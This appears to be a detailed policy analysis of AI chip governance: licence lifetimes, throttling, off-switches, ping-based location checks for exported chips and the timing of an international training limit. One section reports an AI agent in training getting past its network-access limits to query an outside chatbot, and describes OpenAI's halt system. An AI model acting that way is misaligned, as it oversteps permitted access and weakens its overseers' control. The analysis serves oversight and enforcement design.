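Nvidia's software slows an unlicensed virtual machine in stages, which gives an honest customer time to fix a mistake. An AI regulator would also find that most missed deadlines had innocent causes, but in rare cases the cause could be a forbidden training run. The right response to a missed deadline depends on how likely it is that the chip is being used to break the rules, and on how much damage a wrong guess would do.

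### How much silence proves

Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator oversees 1,000 sites. Each site has two innocent outages a year that last longer than a day, and one site a year stops reporting to hide a violation. If the regulator raises an alarm after one day without a report, it will raise 2,000 false alarms a year and one real one. If one in a hundred innocent outages lasts a week, waiting seven days cuts the false alarms to 20.

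| Alarm after | Innocent alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is a violation | FLOP on 100,000 H100s before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2,000 | 1 in 2,001 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 7 days | 20 | 1 in 21 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

The second row assumes that the violator stays silent for more than a week. A violator who reconnects after six days raises no alarm and may already have performed 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a seven-day limit also needs a cap on total offline time.

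The odds also depend on how common cheating is, which nobody knows. With ten violations a year instead of one, the chance that an alarm is a violation would rise to 1 in 201 after one day and 1 in 3 after seven. Even then, most sites that a regulator punished for failing to report for a week would be innocent.

The regulator could investigate every alarm in person only with the longer limit. If two inspectors made a three-day trip for each alarm, the 2,000 alarms under the shorter limit would take 12,000 inspector-days, or about 55 full-time inspectors. The 20 alarms under the longer limit would take 120 inspector-days, a little over half of one inspector's working year. An automatic message asking for an explanation costs almost nothing, so the regulator could send one after a day and involve staff after a week.

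Some false alarms are easy to recognise. The regulator can use public data on internet traffic, such as Cloudflare's, to confirm that a whole region lost its connection, although a cheater might exploit a real outage. If only 40 of a site's 10,000 chips stop reporting, the site's internet connection is probably not the cause. The chips may have broken, or somebody may have removed them, so the regulator could ask the operator to keep any broken chips for inspection.

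*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a similar approach to chips that seem to be in the wrong place. Investigators would treat each alert as a lead and follow it up with a physical inspection.

### What a counter shows after reconnection

Most sites that stop reporting will come back online. Each chip can then send a signed running total of its work, and the regulator can subtract the last total it received before the outage to find how much work the chip did offline. This works only if the chip's counter survives restarts and the owner can't reset it.

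An H100 training at 40% of its peak speed for ten days adds about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to its total. If the total has risen by only 10¹⁹, the chip was almost idle and the regulator can probably close the case. If it has risen by 3.4 × 10²⁰, the chip worked nearly non-stop.

Heavy use while a chip isn't reporting doesn't prove a violation, because an authorised training run can continue through a network failure. But it can be inconsistent with the operator's explanation for the missed deadline. For example, chips that answer customers' queries over the internet should have little to do when the site has no connection. If the operator says they were serving customers throughout, the regulator can ask how the customers reached them.

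A single total doesn't show when the work took place. Ten days at a tenth of full speed and one day at full speed give the same total. A chip with a trustworthy clock could also store hourly readings. At 100 bytes each, ten days of readings would take up 24 kilobytes per chip, or 2.4 gigabytes for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

Even hourly readings can't identify the program, the data or the other chips that took part. Shavit's snapshots of model weights could provide some of this information. Readings also don't help if the chip never reconnects, and an owner with something to hide has a reason to keep it offline. Under a licensing scheme, though, the owner would eventually need a new licence, and the regulator could refuse to issue one until it had the readings.

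### From an alert to a full lock

A regulator has other options besides ignoring a chip that misses its deadline or locking it. The table shows what a cheater with 100,000 H100s could still do in the 30 days after each response took effect, assuming the usual training speed.

| Response | Computation left to a cheater | Harm to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 10²⁶ FLOP | None |
| Follow-up inquiry | 10²⁶ FLOP, unless the inquiry leads to action | Staff time and perhaps an inspection |
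| Speed cut to 10% | 10²⁵ FLOP | Services lose most of their capacity; training takes ten times as long |
| Speed cut to 1% | 10²⁴ FLOP | Large training runs become impractical; only light work continues |
| Links restricted to groups of 8 chips | 10²⁶ FLOP in total, but 8.3 × 10²¹ in any one group | Large training runs stop; jobs that fit on 8 chips continue |
| Full lock | None | All work stops |

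An inquiry is useful only if the regulator can act on what it learns. If the suspect rents its chips, the cloud provider can suspend the suspect's account or reduce the number of chips it can use. Ansari rates this as possible today, without any new function on the chip. However, this doesn't work on companies that own their data centres, and a customer could move to a provider in a country with looser rules.

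Slowing the chips limits computation directly, but the same percentage affects large and small sites differently. A cluster of 100,000 H100s must slow to 1% of full speed to stay within 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, whereas 1,000 chips can run at full speed without exceeding that limit by much. A regulator could therefore set the slowdown by site size.

Restricting links between chips more precisely targets large training runs. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a critic of such controls, describes a RAND proposal for a "fixed set", which would limit which other chips each chip can communicate with. A company could still answer queries with models small enough to run within one set, but models that need more chips would stop running. A cheater might try to exceed the limit of 8.3 × 10²¹ FLOP per run by passing results between many sets over an ordinary network, so the restriction has to cover slow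 connections as well as fast ones.

Slowing a chip can be at least as disruptive as locking it. If one of the 16,384 chips in a synchronous training job is mistakenly slowed to a tenth of its speed, the whole job may slow to nearly the same pace until the software removes that chip. A chip that stops completely is easier to notice and replace.

A regulator can't send these restrictions to a disconnected chip, so the licence must already contain them. Suppose a chip renews on day 0 and then loses contact. Its licence could allow full speed until day 14 and a tenth of full speed until day 30, when the chip would lock. A cheater with 100,000 chips would then get 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. With weekly renewals, an honest operator would have a week after the first missed renewal before anything slowed. It could then keep its most important services going for another 16 days while it restored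 contact.

This seems a better use of the grace period than 23 days at full speed followed by a sudden stop. It would require a secure clock and a reliable way to throttle the chip, two of the hardest parts of a licensing scheme to protect.

### Saving the work and restoring the chip

A lock does less damage if the operator knows exactly when it will happen. If a training job saves its model once an hour and the chips stop without warning, the job loses half an hour of work on average. On 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $100,000. The operator can avoid this loss if the software announces the expiry in advance and saves the model just before it. The warning gives a cheater no extra running time because it doesn't extend the deadline.

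With the security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the software would have to save the model before the first block used up its balance, because a copy saved later might contain errors. The warning should therefore depend on the lowest balance on the chip, not the average.

A locked chip could also let its owner copy data out of memory but not run new calculations. A cheater would gain little from this, since anyone running a long job saves copies anyway.

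An ordinary lock can be lifted without repairing the chip. In Petrie's firmware design, a new licence is enough. The regulator's decision is likely to take the most time. If a review takes five days, a locked cluster of 100,000 chips loses 12 million chip-hours, worth $24 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The regulator could reduce that loss by issuing one-day licences during the review to sites that had sent their counter readings and a plausible explanation. Five such licences would let a guilty operator with 100,000 chips perform another 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or a tenth of that if the licences limited the chips to a tenth of full speed. For chips that burn a fuse for each licence, a single five-day licence would be better because it would use one bit instead of five.

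Signs of tampering may justify a harsher response than a missed deadline. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) suggests that a chip could permanently disable itself if it detected tampering, for instance by igniting nanothermite, which burns at very high temperatures. One of its options would also destroy the chip if the protective circuit lost power, so that an attacker couldn't disable the circuit by draining its battery. But a flat battery could then also destroy a chip sitting in an honest owner's warehouse. The response to a missed deadline should be reversible, because the usual cause is a fault that somebody can fix.

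### The case against any lock

Nvidia publicly opposes these schemes, most of which would need its cooperation. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argues that a built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

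Reber's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way for the government to read them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a researcher at AT&T revealed a major design flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone included the chip. The comparison is imperfect because a licence doesn't give anyone access to a user's data, but the Clipper chip shows that a government-required control can contain a serious flaw despite official assurances.

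The Center fears that an attacker could use a lock to disable large numbers of chips. People could die if hospitals or critical infrastructure depended on those chips and their systems had no safe way to shut down or switch to a backup. Old chips would add to the danger because they could retain a flaw long after it was fixed in newer models.

Reber also says that Nvidia's GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. This is a strong argument against locking every GPU, but a weaker one against CNAS's proposal, which covers only high-performance data-centre chips. A hospital might still rely on software running in one of those data centres.

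A lock could also drive away foreign buyers. The Center expects some countries to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Even chips without a lock have drawn suspicion. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had a backdoor, which Nvidia denied. If the US government could refuse to renew a chip's licence, Nvidia could no longer give foreign buyers the same assurance.

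Nvidia objects less to reporting. Reber's post supports monitoring software that customers know about and agree to. By late November 2026, Nvidia had gone further, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). It was requiring cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence to prove where their GPUs were. This limits the customer's choice but doesn't give Nvidia a way to stop the chip.

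R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a November 2026 critique by Mark Dalton, argues that the Chip Security Act would create two new targets for attackers. One is the chip's secure enclave, the isolated area that holds its attestation keys, because regulators would have to add a communication path to it. The other is a worldwide network of 39 to 500 servers that would estimate each chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a signal. Attackers could flood these servers with traffic or delay the signals.

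Dalton's two objections concern location checks, and they apply differently to licences. Petrie's firmware needs no new communication path, but it adds code to a trusted part of the chip, and that code could contain a flaw. Flooding the servers would do more harm in a licensing scheme, because a chip stops after missing enough renewals, whereas a missed location check only deprives the regulator of information.

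Besides criminals and foreign states, attackers may include a misaligned AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions how to protect an international off-switch from human hackers, or from a misaligned AI that could use it to shut down other AI systems.

### How well safeguards answer these objections

One safeguard is to require signatures from several parties. Under Petrie's two-thirds rule, six of nine regulators would have to sign each licence, so a thief would need six keys to forge a licence. But four regulators could block renewals by refusing to sign or by going offline.

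The last column below assumes that each signer is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Signers whose absence blocks renewals | Time each year when nobody can renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 days |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 hours |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | About 40 seconds |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 | 32 days |

Requiring everyone's signature gives the best protection against theft but makes the scheme very fragile. Requiring six of nine signatures protects well against both theft and failure, provided the signers are independent. If all nine used the same software, one bug could stop them all.

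Another reply is that licences expire passively, so the chip doesn't need to accept an "off" command. An attacker who takes over the licence server therefore can't send one to stop every chip at once, and can only withhold new licences while the old ones run out. Somebody who steals the signing key can issue extra licences, which would let smuggled chips run but wouldn't in itself stop legitimate ones.

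Passive expiry doesn't rule out sabotage completely. Someone who stole the signing key could issue a licence with an enormous serial number. Any of Petrie's chips that loaded it would then reject all normal licences, because those have lower numbers. The firmware could prevent this by refusing serial numbers that jump too far ahead.

Losing the authorisation keys could be worse than having them stolen. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently disabled, and it recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Petrie's security blocks have the public key built into their circuits, so nobody could replace it. Chips with a firmware lock would be easier to recover, because the manufacturer could release an update containing a new public key.

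Long licences reduce the disruption from an attack on the server, just as they do for an accidental failure, but they also give a cheater the extra time.

These safeguards deal with hackers and accidents better than with political distrust. A foreign buyer may worry less about a stolen key than about the US government refusing a renewal during a trade dispute. Passive expiry doesn't remove that threat, and a long licence only delays it. Shared signing helps if the buyer's government and its allies hold enough keys to approve a licence without US consent, but then the US could no longer stop those chips by itself. The regulator has to give up some control to make the lock acceptable to such a buyer.

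### Expiry and direct halt orders

Waiting for a licence to expire is too slow in some emergencies. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training got past the limits on its network access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

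OpenAI can now act much faster. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this and tracks every job in which a research model produces output.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, 2026) explains how the order takes effect. Monitoring software, or the staff who use it, sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. Whenever a job asks a model for more output, OpenAI's systems check its status and refuse the request if somebody has marked the job for termination. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the systems briefly store the answers to earlier checks. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the systems refuse all such requests until it is working again.

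This is close to a licence with a lifetime of 35 seconds and no grace period. Training on 100,000 H100s could use 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 35 seconds, compared with 10²⁶ in 30 days. But a failure of Control Room can interrupt every job that depends on it. OpenAI can accept this risk because it runs both the control system and the jobs, and can repair either. If a regulator used the same settings, every licensed data centre would need a continuous connection to the regulator's servers.

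OpenAI's halt order works only inside OpenAI's own connected systems. A cheater who controls the building can disconnect the chips from the network before a regulator's order arrives. An expiring licence would still stop the chips, because its time limit is already stored on them.

US lawmakers have proposed halt orders that apply to companies instead of chips. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system, Stan reports. It would also require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the bill. Experts doubt that a switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres and developers may not control all of those centres.

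Ordering the company to stop avoids putting a remote "off" command on the chip, which Nvidia and other critics fear most. It suits emergencies in which the operator is willing to stop, as OpenAI was in September. If the operator shut down a cluster of 100,000 H100s within an hour of the order, the cluster would perform at most 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in that time at the usual training speed. If the operator ignored the order and the regulator stopped renewing its licences, the chips could run for up to L.

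## How often should exported chips prove where they are?

Of the reporting rules proposed for AI chips, one for export control is closest to becoming US law. Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act would help the Commerce Department find chips smuggled to China. It concerns where a chip is, not what it computes, and a chip that failed a check would keep working. Such a scheme has a reporting interval (R), a tolerated silence (S) and a review time (P), but no licence lifetime or grace period.

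### What one location check proves

The leading method is ping-based location verification. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with its private key. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and the message must go there and back, so a chip that replies after one millisecond can be at most 150 km from the server. IAPS, a US think tank, judged this method less precise than GPS but harder to fool in an early proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

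Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 1,900 km away, so even at the speed of light the round trip would take nearly 13 milliseconds. Any valid reply that arrives sooner rules out China. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is in China, because a busy network or a roundabout route would also delay it.

A regulator could narrow the area where a chip might be by assuming normal internet speeds, which are well below the speed of light. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that a smuggler could use dark fibre (optical cable with no other traffic) to speed up the reply and make a chip seem closer than it is. CSET estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*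 (2026). That is too coarse to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, but easily good enough to tell either from China.

A reply proves only where the chip was at that moment. An owner could unplug the chip a minute later and have it in China the next day. R sets how old the regulator's latest proof can be. A chip also can't reply while it is in a crate or a warehouse, so the regulator needs to set a deadline for the first reply after export. Without that deadline, a chip that smugglers diverted on the way would never be overdue.

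One version of the rule would require a chip to report its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). An owner would normally switch a chip off to transport it, so this report would reveal the move once the chip reconnected. Chips would also need to report at regular intervals, because a smuggler could keep a chip offline after moving it, and the regulator would notice only if another report was due.

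### What the Chip Security Act would require

The *Chip Security Act*, as Rep. Bill Huizenga introduced it in the U.S. House in May 2025, set no interval between location checks. It gave the Commerce secretary 180 days to require advanced chips to have location verification before export, and let the secretary verify their location afterwards "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate".

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026. Its main provisions, which Rehman quotes, allow about four mechanisms, including ping-based verification and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. They don't specify an interval for "periodic", so a monthly audit and an audit every two years would both seem to qualify.

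| | May 2025 text | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within 1 year |
| Exporters must report suspected diversion | Within 180 days | Commerce must issue the rule within 1 year |
| Commerce must assess further mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Further mechanisms, if appropriate | Commerce must require them within 2 years of the assessment | Commerce may require them within 2 years of the assessment |

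The March text also requires a rule for failed checks. Companies would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that enforces export controls, whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a "destination of concern". The rule must allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. That time is a tolerated silence, but the text again sets no number, so Commerce would have to choose both R and S.

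It is also unclear who would choose the mechanism. Rehman thinks Commerce would, while the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes it as the companies' choice. If companies could choose, one might ping its chips daily and another might count them once a year, unless Commerce set a maximum interval for both.

The Act's supporters deny that it would require a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as kill switches and geofencing. The quoted words stop Commerce from using the Act to demand such mechanisms, but they don't stop a manufacturer from adding them, so they are not the ban the Center describes. The May 2025 text had no such clause, and it required Commerce to study ways to modify the functions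 of illegally acquired chips. The wording in the final defence bill will be the version that counts.

As of early December 2026, that text was due within days. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the package on 3 December. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), McGuire expected Congress to pass the measures by the end of the year. If the March deadlines remained, the first mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027, and any further ones until about the end of 2030.

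Without a lock, smuggled chips keep working even after a prompt alert. If 2,000 H100s reached China and trained at the usual speed for five years, they would perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the chips needed 30-day licences and the regulator stopped renewing them, they could perform at most 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Pings compared with inspections

CSET judged methods of verifying a chip's location by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Repeatability matters most for setting an interval, because one check doesn't show where a chip will be a month later. CSET considered physical inspections, inspections of chips sent by post, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria, and the rest fell short on security. Video, for example, is open to real-time deepfakes, which Avellar and Grunewald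 consider a significant threat.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating how much pings and inspections would cost in each and how many diverted chips each method would find. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

The advantage of pings should grow as checks become more frequent. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million exported chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year. Moving from monthly to daily checks would raise the load to only about 12 pings a second, and hourly checks would raise it to about 278.

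Inspectors' work, by contrast, grows in proportion to the number of visits. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, examining a million chips would take 1,000 inspectors if done yearly and 12,000 if done monthly. Reading only serial numbers would be faster, and inspectors could check just a sample, but they would still have to travel to every site.

Inspectors can also be fooled by replicas, whereas a replica without the chip's private key could not sign a reply to a ping. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, a server maker. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

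CSET suggests using inspections to follow up alerts. It also suggests that BIS first let companies use any adequate method, then decide after a test period whether to prescribe one. It wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent operator to run the servers so that chip makers aren't checking their own customers.

### What a month's delay costs

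A regulator may have only weeks to stop a large training run, but a smuggled chip is useful for years. If the chip would work for five years and the regulator could disable or recover it as soon as it failed a check, a month's delay before that check would give the smuggler less than 2% of the chip's working life.

But BIS can't seize chips inside China, and a reporting scheme gives it no way to disable them remotely. An alert is mainly useful for preventing the next shipment. Feldgoise told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling is impossible, and that the aim is to reduce future diversion by breaking up large smuggling rings.

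AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months, or about 44 a day. Suppose a smuggling ring moves chips to China at that pace and would continue for three years if nobody intervened. Each chip passes a check at its approved site and then disappears. The regulator allows 14 days for repairs (S) and takes another 30 days to investigate and block further exports (P).

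| Reporting interval, R | Exports blocked by | Chips lost by then | Share of the three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Day 45 | 2,000 | 4% |
| 30 days | Day 74 | 3,200 | 7% |
| 90 days | Day 134 | 5,900 | 12% |
| 180 days | Day 224 | 9,800 | 20% |
| 365 days | Day 409 | 17,900 | 37% |
| Any, if nobody acts | Never | 48,000 | 100% |

Checking daily instead of monthly saves about 1,300 chips, or 3% of the total. Shortening the investigation from 30 days to one would save just as many without any extra checks. Intervals of half a year or more lose many more chips, but US rules already include one. According to Avellar and Grunewald, foreign data centres that buy chips under a special authorisation must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

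A month's delay matters more when many smuggling rings are operating. The estimate Tavenner cites works out to nearly 19,000 smuggled chips a month, and that many H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. Daily pings cost hardly more than monthly ones, so BIS has little reason to accept the delay for chips that are online. A monthly interval makes more sense for audits, because each one costs money.

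Every row of the table except the last depends on somebody acting on the alert. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of a smuggling scandal, on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. McGuire notes that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Nvidia's list didn't bind those sellers, which supports CSET's case for making a single body responsible.

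BIS now has a stronger way to respond. On 16 November 2026, the administration issued rules requiring an export licence for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. An export licence is a government permit to ship goods and is separate from the licences that keep a chip running. BIS could refuse a new export licence to a buyer whose earlier chips had stopped reporting, and could set a reporting interval in each export licence without waiting for the Act.

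In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though it doesn't identify particular chips or buyers.

### Recalling chips at random

Rehman objects to "periodic" audits because owners who know the date can prepare for it, as the smuggler does in CNAS's example. Rehman wants visits to be random or at very short notice.

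Avellar and Grunewald propose bringing the chips to the inspectors instead. BIS would keep a register of chips and their owners and pick serial numbers at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship each chosen chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check that it was genuine and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

The number of requests needed depends on what share of a buyer's chips is missing. If half are missing, four requests have a 94% chance of naming at least one missing chip. Reaching a 90% chance takes 22 requests if a tenth are missing, and about 230 if only one in a hundred is missing.

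Avellar and Grunewald expect returns to add little work for data centres, which already replace broken chips. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, operators would replace 4,500 of every million chips each year, and 230 return requests would add only 5%. But a buyer with 2,400 chips would normally replace about 11 a year, so 22 return requests would triple the number it had to remove. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock while it examined the returned chips.

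The short deadline is meant to show that a chip was already in the country. A flight from southern China to Malaysia takes only a few hours, so a smuggler might still get one chip back in time. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip from the wrong country.

The same trick could defeat a ping if S is long. If an owner had 14 days to repair a chip that stops answering, a smuggler could fly the chip back from China, reconnect it on day 13 and blame a faulty cable. Moving thousands of chips this way would be expensive, but moving a few dozen would be easy. BIS could allow time for repairs but still record each time a chip stops answering, then recall some of those chips.

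### What a passing check can miss

A thief who extracted a chip's private key could put it in a small device in Malaysia and send the chip to China. The device would pass every check, so shortening R wouldn't help. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying a GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. The prototype re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, though only in small-scale tests. Random recalls are another defence, because the owner must produce the chip itself.

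An attacker who took over one of the trusted servers could falsify its timings. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of servers near the countries where diversion is most likely, and a central register of where each chip should be. More servers would shorten delays and tighten the limits on distance, but they would also cost more and give attackers more targets.

A site without an internet connection can't answer pings and would have to rely on audits. With quarterly visits and the other settings unchanged, the ring in the example would take about 5,900 chips before BIS blocked its supply, compared with 2,000 under daily pings. BIS could shorten the delay by recalling a few chips between visits.

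An accurate location report may also fail to show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would give the same result in both cases. The November rules also ban China from renting large quantities of the chips it can't buy, and enforcing that ban requires checking who the customers are.

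This is a good reason not to rely on location checks alone, but a weak reason to forgo them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding checks on buyers and on how much computing power cloud companies give each customer. They also argue that a method smugglers can evade may still be worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive.

### Whether chip makers can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

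Foster has an interest in making the Act look practical, so his word alone wouldn't be enough, but the public evidence supports him. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location checks based on reply times. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence rule for foreign cloud companies is further evidence, though the company has given no start date, Voltgrid News reports.

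The claim that location checks are "potentially infeasible" is therefore hard to defend, but the objection that they are "untested" is still partly valid. A prototype doesn't show how often compliant chips would fail a check across thousands of sites and many countries. If one in 1,000 daily checks on a million chips failed for an innocent reason, BIS would receive 1,000 false alerts a day. Retries would clear most of these alerts, but not those caused by faults that affected a whole site.

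Cost is a smaller obstacle. Even the highest estimate for the servers, $12.5 million a year, is less than 3% of the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027. Investigators would probably cost more, and without them the alerts would achieve little.

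## What timing would an international limit on AI training need?

A smuggled chip will be useful for years, so it matters little if BIS learns about it a month late. A limit on AI training leaves much less time to respond. Once a forbidden run finishes, whoever ran it can copy the model to other machines, and locking the chips that trained it no longer helps. The cheater may also be a government with 100,000 chips, skilled engineers and the power to expel inspectors.

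*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty to limit AI training. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and required approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. The aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, before researchers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

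### Warning before the forbidden result

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar timing problem. It checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it needs to discover a diversion before the state has a bomb. Its safeguards glossary therefore lists a conversion time for each material, which is how long a state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimates assume the state has already built the factories, tested the process and made the rest of the weapon.

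| Material | Conversion time | Traditional goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The traditional goals follow the conversion times, but they don't always guarantee a warning in time. A state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in ten days, and a monthly inspection might come almost three weeks later. Inspectors have a little more time than the conversion times in the table, which leave out transport and final assembly.

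The glossary's 2022 entry on timeliness gives no number of months, and the IAEA now plans its inspections state by state. It can check some facilities less intensively in states where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

The agency also distinguishes abrupt from protracted diversion. In an abrupt diversion, a state takes enough material for a bomb at once (about 8 kg of plutonium). In a protracted one, it takes small amounts over a longer period until they add up to a bomb. Inspections during the year can reveal abrupt diversion, while a full accounting of the material can reveal the protracted kind. For a training limit, the licence lifetime addresses abrupt violations, and the cap on total offline time addresses protracted ones.

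### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Warning of a forbidden training run has to come while the run is still in progress, because a state that has completed the run already has the model. By contrast, a state that has diverted 8 kg of plutonium still has to make a weapon from it, which gives other governments time to intervene.

The time available also varies far more between AI training sites than between nuclear sites. Nuclear conversion times depend mainly on the material, so one timetable can cover many countries. At the training speed assumed throughout, 1,000 H100s take 29 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, while 100,000 take seven hours, so a monthly check could be adequate for a small cluster but far too infrequent for a large one.

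The link between 10²⁴ FLOP and a dangerous model is also much weaker than the physical link between 8 kg of plutonium and a bomb. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, to keep the same level of ability out of reach, a regulator would have to cut a seven-hour deadline to about two hours and 20 minutes after one year. This is one reason the draft treaty would also restrict research into better training methods.

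AI chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect. A chip can contain a timer that stops it, whereas an inspector who discovers that plutonium is missing still has to find it.

### What the main proposals specify

The draft treaty relies mainly on people and equipment at each site. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under continuous verification. The methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, and reruns of the operator's declared work. They could also include on-chip functions, such as one that lets the treaty's governing council deactivate chips remotely. If these methods didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved equipment would confirm that they stayed off.

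Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip boundary partly by asking how long a cheater would need. They calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. They don't set an interval for chips to report or renew a licence, but the draft contains several other deadlines:

| Obligation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Give the treaty body a register of all large clusters | 120 days after the treaty takes effect |
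| Update the register | At least every 90 days |
| Announce a planned transfer of chips | 14 days before it |
| Answer another state's complaint | Acknowledge it in 36 hours, explain within 5 days |
| Let inspectors into a suspected site | 24 hours after the council calls for an inspection |
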